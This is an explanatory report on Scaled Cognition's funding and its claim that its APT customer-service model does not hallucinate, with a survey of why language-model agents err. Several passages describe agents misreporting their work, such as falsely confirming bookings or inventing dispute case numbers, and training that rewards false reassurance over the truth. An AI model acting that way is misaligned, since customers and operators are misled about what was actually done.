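# Scaled Cognition's $100 million funding round and its claim to have built AI that does not hallucinate

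## What did Scaled Cognition announce in June 2026, and who is behind it?

Scaled Cognition is a small artificial intelligence company in Mountain View, California. Its main product is APT (Agentic Pretrained Transformer), a model that businesses use to automate customer service tasks such as looking up an account, issuing a refund or changing a booking. Dan Roth, the chief executive, and Dan Klein, the chief technology officer, founded the company after selling an earlier one to Microsoft in 2018. On 25 June 2026 they announced that they had raised $100 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm.

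Along with the funding, the company claimed that APT does not hallucinate, meaning roughly that it does not make things up. Khosla went further and said that it will not give a wrong answer. The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* pointed out that few people in the field would put it so flatly, since the models they build work on probability.

### How an automated refund works

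Suppose an airline passenger asks in the website's chat to cancel tomorrow's flight and get a refund.

The software that reads her message and writes the reply is a language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model builds its reply one token at a time, choosing each because it is likely to follow the ones before. On its own it can only write text, such as a courteous paragraph about refunds. It cannot access her booking or move money.

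For that, the airline needs an agent, an AI system that takes actions in other software as well as producing text. It works through API calls, which are structured requests from one program to another. One call sends her booking number to the reservation system and brings back the record, with her name, fare and date of purchase. Another cancels the seat, and a third sends the money to her card. In an April 2026 interview on Chain of Thought, Conor Bronsdon's podcast about AI engineering, Klein said that an agent has to take actions that have consequences, so a program that finds a passage in a document and answers questions about it does not qualify, even if it chats. He also contrasted a smart speaker, which plays whatever song its owner asks for, with a bank's agent, which must consider the bank's goals and rules as well as the customer's wishes.

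Those rules, called the policy, define what the agent may say or do, and for whom. Suppose this airline refunds its cheapest fares only within 24 hours of purchase and offers a voucher after that. If the passenger bought one of those fares last week, the agent should offer her a voucher, however she words her request and however sympathetic her reasons are.

A hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is not supported by the facts or records it should be based on. For example, the agent might tell her the fare is $412 when the record shows $214. Klein gave similar examples on the podcast: a bank balance that is not the customer's, a refund policy for a different frequent-flyer status, and a flight that the system reports as booked when it is not.

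Klein also admitted that people use the word "hallucination" loosely. When a system retrieves the correct rule and rewords it, the meaning may shift a little, and he asked where paraphrase ends and invention begins. He did not answer, but anyone who counts hallucinations or promises that there will be none has to decide where that line is.

### The terms of the round

Scaled Cognition (2026) described the $100 million as a Series A, which is usually a company's first large funding round after its initial "seed" money. It said it would use the money to expand its research team and get its software into use at large companies faster. The sum is large for a Series A, though AI labs have raised more. Axios (2026) listed the deal the next day in a newsletter that also included Series A rounds of $20 million and $15 million for two other American start-ups, and a $320 million round for General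 Intuition, an AI lab that trains on video-game footage. Khosla Ventures led both that round and Scaled Cognition's.

Genesys, which sells call-centre software, has also invested in Scaled Cognition, though it is not entirely clear whether it did so in this round. Scaled Cognition wrote in its release only that Genesys "has also invested", which could refer to an investment of undisclosed size that the two companies announced alongside a partnership in October 2025. But Axios and Steven Rosenbush of the Wall Street Journal both named Genesys as a participant in the new round, so it most likely invested twice. Genesys is also a customer and uses APT in its own product.

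The $750 million valuation comes only from the Journal, where Rosenbush (2026) reported it in *Scaled Cognition Proposes a More ‘Reliable’ Approach to AI* without naming a source. Neither the company's press release nor Axios gave a valuation. The Next Web and the technology news site SiliconANGLE were among the outlets that repeated the figure, but both credited the Journal, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

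Rosenbush also did not specify whether the $750 million is a pre-money or a post-money valuation, that is, whether it leaves out the new cash or includes it. The difference changes how much of the company the investors bought, assuming that they received newly issued shares for the whole sum:

- If the figure is post-money, the company was worth $650 million before the round, and the investors' share is 100/750, or about 13.3%.
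- If it is pre-money, the company is worth $850 million with the cash in the bank, and the share is 100/850, or about 11.8%.

SiliconANGLE's *Scaled Cognition nabs $100M to automate high stakes customer interactions* (2026) describes the company as "now worth" $750 million, which fits the post-money reading better. But the figure came from the Journal, so the wording suggests little more than how one reporter understood it.

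Either way, the price is high for a company this size. Khosla Ventures' portfolio entry, *Scaled Cognition*, lists 11 to 50 employees. At 50 employees, $750 million comes to $15 million per employee.

### The founders and their earlier companies

Part of what the investors were paying for was presumably the founders' record. Klein is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads a research group in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He won the Grace Murray Hopper Award of the Association for Computing Machinery for work on grammar induction, which means getting a computer to infer the grammar of a language from examples. He had also co-founded Adap.tv, which AOL bought for $405 million. Roth came up through speech technology. According to *Microsoft Acquires Semantic Machines to Make Speech Engines More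 Conversational* (2018), a report on the trade site Voicebot, he and Damon Pender sold a company called Voice Signal to the speech-recognition firm Nuance for $300 million in 2007. (Another Dan Roth works on language and AI, as a professor and as chief AI scientist at Oracle; the University of Pennsylvania's *Dan Roth* page is his biography.)

The two worked together at Semantic Machines, in Berkeley. Fortune (2018) described its product as voice agents that could speak like a person, understand the answers and do tasks such as making appointments for a user, much as Google had just demonstrated with Duplex. The team included Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, and Larry Gillick, formerly chief speech scientist for Apple's Siri. Microsoft (2018) announced on 20 May 2018 that it had bought the company and would set up a conversational AI centre in Berkeley. The price was not disclosed, according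 to eWeek's *Microsoft Acquires Semantic Machines in Conversational AI Push* (2018).

Scaled Cognition now calls Semantic Machines one of the first "agentic AI" companies. Microsoft used the term "conversational AI" instead in its 2018 announcement, but the newer label is fair for software that books an appointment.

Roth became Microsoft's corporate vice president for conversational AI, and Klein became a technical fellow, one of the company's senior technical posts. According to the notes to the *Chain of Thought* interview, Klein saw somebody build a prototype that astonished everyone every few weeks, but three months later the project would be dead because the company could not ship it. Roth likewise said in the June announcement that a system could hold one spectacular conversation, and then the data would show that it had been making grievous errors. Both men say this is why they started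 Scaled Cognition. That is their own account, but it fits with what they went on to build. Roth blames the architecture of the models, and neither man claims that Microsoft was short of money or talent.

SiliconANGLE says the company began in 2022, while Khosla Ventures, an investor since the seed round, says 2023. Accounts of when Klein left Microsoft also differ. The Org's *Dan Klein*, a profile in a directory of company staff, lists him there from 2018 to 2022, while Bronsdon introduced him as having spent five years there after the sale, which would run into 2023. The company may simply have existed on paper for some months before its founders worked at it full time, which would explain the differences.

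### The seed round and the first model

In a post on X, which Mike Gold's *Research Notes* reproduces without a date, the company said that Khosla Ventures had led its $21 million seed round. It also said that a team in the United States had built its first system, APT-1, for less than $11 million in total, and that APT-1 ranked first on "agentic benchmarks", standard tests of how well an agent completes its tasks.

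So APT-1 cost at most about half of the seed money. The new round is nearly five times the size of the seed, and the two total $121 million, not counting whatever Genesys invested in 2025. Klein says the cost was low because the largest AI companies are paying for breadth, and a model with a narrow job can do without most of it. But the $11 million covers only the first version. Bronsdon called it a prototype, and Klein answered that the company's more recent models are "increasingly large". The cost of building the current one is not public.

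Trademark filings give a rough idea of the model's age. Trea's *Scaled Cognition, Inc*, a database entry, lists an application for the name APT on 1 October 2024 and one for APT-2 on 21 May 2025. But the partnership announcement of October 2025 was about APT-1, and in June 2026 the company referred only to "APT". Readers of the funding announcement cannot tell which version customers are running or whether APT-2 ever became a product, which makes it hard to compare older test results with the company's newer claims.

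### The claim

Khosla's version is the strongest. In the June announcement he called APT "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". The company's own wording there was that APT offers the conversational quality of the leading models "while eliminating hallucinations and guaranteeing policy-adherent performance", a combination that it markets as Super-Reliable Intelligence. Roth was blunter in a post the same day, which Signalbase's *Scaled Cognition Raises $100* quotes: "LLMs lie. We build models that tell the truth." (An LLM is a large language model.)

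These are different promises, as the example of the passenger with the cancelled flight shows. If the airline's database lists the wrong fare and the agent repeats it faithfully, she gets a wrong answer without any hallucination. The same is true if she has two bookings and the agent looks up the wrong one. An agent can also violate policy without inventing anything, for example by paying a refund that breaks the airline's rules. A model could therefore be free of hallucinations and still fall well short of what Khosla said about it.

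The company had been making versions of this promise since at least October 2025, when its homepage, titled *Conversational AI You Can Actually Trust*, offered "zero hallucinations" and outcomes "guaranteed by design". Its joint announcement with Genesys that month was inconsistent. According to one paragraph, APT-1 had the ability to eliminate hallucinations, but a few paragraphs later it "can help eliminate" them. The difference matters to buyers because many products can help eliminate hallucinations.

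The founders' claims are more limited when they speak at length. Klein told Bronsdon that his company had designed its model to avoid "huge classes" of hallucinations, which is not the same as avoiding all of them. Roth told Rosenbush that AI systems must be "provably reliable" before people can trust them, but added that his company's techniques work because its customers use the model in limited domains, and that they "don't really work" for someone who tries to apply them to everything. Khosla described APT to the Journal as a separate model for the parts of a system that cannot tolerate hallucination, within a design that sends other parts of a query elsewhere.

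Taken together, those remarks amount roughly to the claim that, within a narrow business setting, the model's design rules out certain kinds of error in the parts of a conversation where that is most needed. This is much more modest and easier to believe than the claim that a model is never wrong, and it is closer to what an engineer could check.

Almost everyone who has publicly vouched for the claim has a stake in the company. Roth and Klein run it, Khosla's firm has led both of its rounds, and Genesys is an investor as well as a customer. Rosenbush quoted one outsider, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks and, like Klein, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Stoica had been briefed on the work and said he had no commercial involvement with the firm. He argued that people cannot check hundreds of thousands of lines of AI-written code by hand, so businesses need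 reliability that software can enforce. In the remarks Rosenbush quoted, he did not say whether APT provides that reliability.

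## Why do agents built on language models make mistakes that companies cannot accept?

Klein argues that agents make these mistakes because companies want the truth from a technology that produces plausible text. He made the case at length in the April 2026 interview, *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines* (Bronsdon, 2026). Klein sells an alternative, so he benefits if people accept this explanation. But other researchers have studied most of the same problems, and their results support some of his points better than others.

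### Plausible text and prompts

Klein starts with the original job of language models, which was to help speech recognisers choose between words that sound the same. An early recogniser had an acoustic component that matched sounds to words, but it could not tell "no" from "know", so the language model scored which wording a person was more likely to have used. Today's models have learned far richer patterns, including a great deal about the world, but Klein argues that they still base their output on what is plausible. Plausible output suits users of an image generator, who want something invented, much better than it suits a bank.

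A passenger who bought a cheap fare last week might ask for her money back. "Your refund will arrive within seven days" is a plausible reply from an airline, but whether it is true depends on the airline's rule and the date she bought the ticket. A model given both will usually answer correctly, because the correct answer is then also the likely one, but the airline has no guarantee that it will.

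The airline controls the model mainly through the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the passenger's message. On Chain of Thought, Klein called a prompt a hint. In ordinary software, a programmer can write a rule that blocks refunds after 24 hours, and the computer will apply it every time. Programmers build large systems out of small parts like this, each with a known output for a given input. A sentence in a prompt has no fixed meaning, and nothing forces the model to follow it. If the model doesn't, the developer can reword the sentence, put it in capitals or add exclamation marks. Klein said that after adding several exclamation marks, you begin to suspect that this approach won't lead to a controllable technology.

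He also said that the model does not distinguish knowledge from guesses. A person can generally tell whether she knows the answer to a question, has a hunch or has no idea. Klein calls this ability metacognition and thinks ordinary language models lack it. They produce likely tokens in every case, and people label the results "truth" or "hallucination" afterwards.

The errors are hard to find because the false sentences read as well as the true ones. Older translation software gave users some warning, since a clumsy sentence was often inaccurate too. Companies notice the absurd answers but miss errors that sound plausible. Klein says that when his team examines a system whose hallucination rate already worries a client, the true rate is often five times what the client has seen.

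Nobody outside the company can check the factor of five. Klein did not say how many systems his team had examined or how it counted hallucinations. The term is loose, and counting more strictly will turn up more errors in any model. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, because a reviewer who skims transcripts for things that look wrong will miss errors that look right.

Companies can tolerate few such errors once an agent takes actions. If one customer in ten hears that the agent has booked a flight when it hasn't, Klein said, the company cannot ship the product. He would rather have a system that handles 70% of situations correctly every time than one that gets 90% right on average, because the company can put the first to work on that 70%. (Researchers have a measure of this kind of consistency, called pass^k.)

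### Can a second model catch the errors?

Klein thinks that having a second model check the first one's work mostly fails to solve the problem. Suppose the first model gets 80% of turns right, where a turn is one customer message and the agent's response, and the second model's checks are also right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20% of turns, or 4%. But a conversation might have 20 turns, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.96^20, or about 44%, so more than half of customers would run into a mistake.

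Klein thinks even this is too generous, because a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. He guesses that the pair would get about 82% of turns right. At that rate, only about 2% of 20-turn conversations (0.82^20) would be free of errors, compared with about 1% without a checker.

The numbers are made up for illustration, and a real agent may do much better than 80%. But to complete 99 in 100 conversations of 20 turns without an error, an agent can make only about one mistake in 2,000 turns.

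This calculation overstates how much the checker helps by assuming that somebody correctly fixes every turn it flags. A checker that is wrong 20% of the time will also reject good answers. It would flag 16% of turns correctly and another 16% wrongly, so staff or another model would have to deal with almost a third of the conversation. The calculation also treats every turn as equally risky, which overstates the danger in the many turns where the customer is only saying thank you.

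There is good evidence for Klein's claim that models fail together, though not for his 82% figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the first, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

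Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the start-up Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A checker bought from another supplier may therefore make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

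This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong, and Klein's 82% depends on that frequency. It is more relevant to a checker that works out its own answer and compares the two, because such a checker misses an error when the answers match. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A company that has a model grade its customer service agent could get an inflated score for the same reason.

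### A million steps without an error

Klein also said that it is very hard to build reliability into a noisy system. The best counterexample comes from the research lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. They point out that computers and phone networks already work this way, using error correction to compensate for bits that are constantly lost or flipped.

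The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier experiments, leading models asked for the whole solution at once did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request for every move. They gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The software collected several answers to each request and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a model that writes at length about an easy step has probably made a mistake. About one in ten long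 answers was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones.

The mathematics of the vote is simple if there is only one rival answer and the errors are independent. When each answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With a lead of three votes, Klein's 80% model gets each turn right 98.5% of the time and completes about 73% of 20-turn conversations without an error. A lead of five raises those figures to 99.9% and 98%. A lead of five takes about eight answers per turn on average, so Klein's complaint about cost still applies, but the method makes a poor model much more reliable. The necessary lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

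Voting depends on the errors being independent, or nearly so. In a trial on 10,000 steps, the researchers ran the model twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. The strict rule about format and length helped mostly by removing errors that would otherwise have recurred on the same step.

Voting suits tasks where somebody already knows the method, each step is small, and every step has one right answer that the model gives more often than any wrong one. The software must also recognize when two answers match. Some of the airline's tasks meet these conditions, such as copying a booking number or working out how many hours have passed since the purchase. But there is no agreed list of steps for answering a muddled message from an upset passenger, and two good replies will rarely use the same words.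 If the model misreads the refund rule, it may well misread it the same way eight times, and the wrong answer will then win the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish following a known plan, which they call "execution", from working out the plan, which they call "insight", and they tested only execution. So Klein is right about the difficult judgements in a conversation but too pessimistic about the routine steps. He would probably reply that a model that gets those steps right the first time is still cheaper.

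### Why models guess

The passenger would often be better served if the agent said it did not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives a well-known explanation of why models seldom do so. It begins with a small test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

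Their account has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Under fairly mild assumptions, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting a test set of half true statements and half plausible false ones.

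For some facts the sorting is hopeless. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The mathematics gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining, even if every sentence in the text was true. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would also be a very poor imitation of the text. (This result is narrower than the proofs by other researchers that hallucination is unavoidable.)

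The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct this, but the paper argues that the tests used to evaluate models reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models for high scores are in effect training them to guess when they are unsure, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages students to answer every question.

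"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points and a right answer earns one. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.9 points. Below 90%, the model scores better on average by declining to answer, which earns zero.

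Human raters add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Klein made a similar point with an imaginary delivery company that trains its agent to win good ratings from customers. When the database shows that a parcel is lost, customers will give "your package is lost" a thumbs down and "it will be there tomorrow" a thumbs up, so the training favours the false answer.

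This evidence supports Klein's view that models present guesses as facts, but suggests that he overstated the cause when he said that a model does not distinguish internally between the two. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before the second stage of training and much less well after it. Models seem to contain some information about which of their answers are guesses, but training does little to reward using it. If so, developers could reduce guessing a good deal without abandoning ordinary language models.

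### How often leading models guess in 2026

They have begun to do so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. The benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. When introducing it, Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same complaint as Kalai and colleagues, that other tests encourage models to attempt every question.

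The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) defines this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, with the rest being partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September, down from 92% for the model before it.

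The figures for earlier models come from two reports in The Decoder on the same test, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

| Developer | November 2025 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 81% | GPT-5.5, 86% | GPT-6 Astra, 51% |

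In October 2026, between its tests of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That should matter little here, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right.

The rate measures wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, the best result at the time, and guessed wrongly on 86% of the remaining 43%, so about 37% of its responses overall were wrong. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon's overall score of 54, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its guessing rate of 11% together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. It mostly declined to answer the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, but for an airline,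 an agent that passes a question to a human is much less of a problem than one that invents a fare.

The questions test a model's recall, whereas an airline's agent can look up the booking, so these rates do not predict how often such an agent would mislead a customer. They do show that the tendency to guess varies greatly between models of similar ability, and that Google cut it by more than half in a year.

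### Has progress levelled off?

Klein also told Bronsdon that progress from making models larger had flattened. New technologies follow an S-curve, he said, improving so quickly at first that the growth looks exponential, and then levelling off. He thinks language models are essentially a condensed version of the web, that developers have used up the best of its text, and that the next big gains will come from new ideas. A company that believes this has little reason to wait for the next general model and more reason to buy a specialised one.

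Results from the rest of 2026 went against this view. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar puzzles, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* noted that this result relied on software adapted to OpenAI's model, and that the score on the standard setup was 62.7%. Even factual knowledge, where Klein's argument about the web should apply most directly, kept improving. The best accuracy on the Artificial Analysis test rose from 53% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026 and 68% that autumn, although the firm had by then removed the easy questions.

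The year's results do not refute Klein's claim, which was only about gains from size alone. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on several stages of training as well as to large-scale effort, and outsiders cannot separate the two. But the results weaken the commercial conclusion, because a customer who waited six months got a much better general model, whatever caused the improvement.

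His distinction between intelligence and reliability has held up better. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only for answers that meet all of the experts' criteria. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A refund agent rarely faces such problems, but it has to work out what the customer wants in every conversation.

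## How does APT differ from an ordinary language model?

Like other language models, APT works out what the customer wants by prediction. According to the company, APT differs in what it predicts and in how strictly software limits what it can do next. Scaled Cognition has not published APT's architecture, so the public evidence comes from interviews, marketing pages, two business partners, patent filings and the founders' earlier research. Parts of the design are fairly clear from these sources, but the rest is guesswork.

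In an invented example, a bank customer sees an $84.20 charge on her card from a hotel where she never stayed, and asks the bank's agent to get her money back. Her account also shows a $48.20 charge from a grocery shop. The bank's policy lets the agent open a dispute over any charge less than 60 days old. The agent may also credit the money to her account while the bank investigates, but only for charges of up to $50, so the hotel charge does not qualify.

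An ordinary agent could make several mistakes here and still sound helpful. It could misstate the amount as $82.40, or dispute the groceries instead of the hotel. It could promise her the temporary credit. If the bank's dispute system failed to respond, the agent could still tell her that the dispute was open and make up a case number.

### Actions as well as words

APT predicts structured objects, such as programs and system queries, as well as tokens, as Rosenbush reported in June 2026. A structured object has named parts in fixed places. For the disputed charge, it might be a call to the function `file_dispute`, with one part for the charge's number in the bank's records and another for the reason. The bank's software receives this call, and the customer reads a sentence.

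Ordinary agents also make API calls, so that ability does not set APT apart. They usually write the call as text, one token at a time, for another program to read and carry out. Klein argued on Chain of Thought that programmers can make rules about actions because actions have fixed meanings, which tokens lack. For example, a bank can forbid the action of crediting an account, but it gains nothing by forbidding the word "credit". Klein said that APT gives actions and information "first-class status", a programmer's term for things that a system handles directly.

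He did not explain what this means inside the model. APT might have a separate component that selects actions from a list, or it might write them as tokens under strict rules about which tokens can come next. But it is probably still a language model with additions. *How Scaled Cognition built reliable LLMs for regulated industries*, a customer story from Weights & Biases, describes APT-1 as the leading member of a "proprietary LLM family" and mentions "some modifications to the underlying models". Scaled Cognition uses Weights & Biases' software to monitor its training runs. The T in APT stands for transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Khosla said in Scaled Cognition's funding announcement that the company had developed a different approach and then combined it with the best of LLMs.

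Bronsdon said on the podcast that the company had built its model from scratch. In reply, Klein described the model's design and data but did not say whether training had started from somebody else's model. Starting from an existing open model would save a lot of money and would fit Khosla's remark and the low cost of APT-1, but neither the company nor its partners have said that this happened.

### How constrained decoding works

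If APT writes its calls as tokens, the obvious way to enforce rules on them is constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any token that would break a given format. Scaled Cognition applied for a patent on "Intelligent constrained decoding" in June 2024, according to Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent applications.

Normally the software picks each token according to the probabilities that the model gives. In constrained decoding, it first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which engineers call masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again, which is renormalising. If p(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, the new probability is

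p′(t) = p(t) / (the sum of p(s) over all allowed tokens s).

Suppose the agent is filling in the amount on the dispute form and has just written a dollar sign. The software allows only amounts that appear on the customer's account, which are $84.20 and $48.20. With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
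| 84 | 70% | Yes | 93.3% |
| 82 | 15% | No | 0% |
| 80 | 10% | No | 0% |
| 48 | 5% | Yes | 6.7% |

The two allowed tokens had 75% of the probability between them, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.75. Once the agent has written "84", the only allowed continuation is ".20", which now has a probability of 100% whatever the model predicted. Masking prevents the agent from inventing an amount such as $82.40, which matches no charge on the account. But the agent can still choose the wrong charge, and the chance that it disputes the groceries has risen from 5% to 6.7%.

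The software must determine which tokens to allow at each point, often by using an automaton, a chart of numbered states that lists what can follow each one. Dang, Song and colleagues draw one in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* for a record with a single field, "x", that holds a whole number. The chart allows an opening brace, the field's name, a colon, digits and a closing brace, in that order. The chart for a bank's dispute form would be larger but would work in the same way. Tokens don't line up neatly with the symbols of the format, so the automaton has to accept every valid way of splitting the text. For example, a model might write "84.20" as one token or as several.

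Training alone would not give the same assurance. Google's *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* notes that tuning a model on a format makes it follow the format more often but does not guarantee it, especially if the model is small. The point about small models is relevant to APT, which the company describes as smaller than the leading models.

Constrained decoding has a less obvious drawback. *The Parser Already Knows*, by Özgü, Wu and colleagues, explains that masking distorts the model's probabilities and often favours valid output that isn't the best available. Suppose the bank's system has two functions, `file_dispute` and `open_ticket`, and the second only logs a general complaint. The model gives "open" a 60% chance of being the first token and "file" a 40% chance. "Open" is more likely because `open_dispute` would be a natural name for the dispute function, though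 no function has that name. After "open", the model gives "_ticket" only a 5% chance, while after "file" it gives "_dispute" a 90% chance.

Multiplying these figures gives 3% for `open_ticket` and 36% for `file_dispute`. If the software compared whole calls and ignored the invalid ones, it would choose the dispute 92% of the time (36 out of 39). But masking works one token at a time, without looking ahead. It allows "open" because a valid function name begins that way, so 60% of the time the agent has to finish with "_ticket". The call is valid, but the bank logs a complaint instead of the dispute the customer asked for.

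Reddy, Walker and colleagues describe the same danger for API calls in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. They say it arises when the model gives little probability to the valid continuations, and they propose a two-step procedure in which the model's own draft guides the constrained version. Another remedy is to sample repeatedly until the proportions are right, but Özgü and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing. The word "intelligent" in the title of Scaled Cognition's application may refer to such a remedy, though a title is weak evidence.

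### The founders' earlier systems

Klein and Roth were working on related ideas at Microsoft several years before APT. Both co-wrote the Semantic Machines team's paper *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020). At the time, many conversational systems kept track of a request by filling in a fixed form, with slots for details such as the date and place. These systems were easy to train but hard to extend. The alternative was a neural network that kept its own record of the conversation as a long list of numbers, but this was so unconstrained that the network failed to learn a useful record.

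The Microsoft team had the model translate each message from the user into a short program instead. Software ran the program and added the program and its result to the dataflow graph, a growing diagram of the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when the next retreat is. The model writes a program that searches the calendar for a future event with that name, and the search returns 27 April at 9 am. When the user asks what day of the week that is, the model writes `dayOfWeek(refer())`. The function `refer` retrieves the date from the graph.

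So the model does not write the date again and cannot miscopy it. In the bank's case, if the customer asked when "that charge" went through, the program would look up the date of whichever charge `refer` returned. Another function, `revise`, handles corrections. If the agent had looked up the grocery charge and the customer said she meant the hotel one, `revise` would repeat the search with only the merchant changed.

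Bufe and colleagues collected about 40,000 conversations about calendars, places, people and the weather to train and test the system. Giving the model explicit functions for referring back reduced its error rate by 5.9% over all turns, and by 10.9% on turns that referred back. The experiments used a hand-written rule to determine what "that" meant, mostly by preferring whatever had come up most recently, so a user who meant something else could still get a true answer about the wrong thing.

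Klein and several of the same colleagues then adapted the idea to large language models in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (Shin, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Language models learn to write natural language, but programs need a strict format, so they had the model rephrase each request in a limited form of English that software could convert into a program automatically. "That hotel thing isn't mine" might become "file a dispute for the charge from the hotel". The method needed little training data and did much better than earlier methods given the same amount.

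These two papers deal mainly with understanding the user. In the 2020 system, a separate trained model with access to the program's result wrote the reply, but nothing forced it to report that result correctly. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (2022), which Klein also co-wrote, addressed this problem. Its system used hand-written rules to turn the program's result into a grammar of acceptable replies. Constrained decoding then kept the language model within that grammar while it chose the most fluent wording.

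This is very close to what Scaled Cognition now advertises, and some of the people are the same. Adam Pauls, who co-wrote the 2020 and 2021 papers, appears on two of the company's patent applications in the Trea database. Anthony Platanios, its vice president of research, is evidently the Emmanouil Antonios Platanios who co-wrote the 2021 paper. The company has probably kept at least part of the approach, though these connections don't prove that APT uses dataflow graphs.

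The approach did not spread widely at the time. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) still argued that it deserved more attention from researchers, and offered a simpler version of the data to make it easier to start. Later that year, ChatGPT drew most of the field towards general models that do everything in text. Klein told Bronsdon that the next advance in a technology may well be an old idea brought back, and APT looks like an example.

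### Copying facts from the records

On the podcast, Klein said that APT tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go. In the bank's case, the $84.20 might carry a label showing that it came from the card system and that the agent can show it to the cardholder. A note from the fraud team about its ongoing investigation of the hotel might carry a label that lets the agent take the note into account but not repeat it to the customer. Security researchers call this information-flow control and have applied it to ordinary software for decades.

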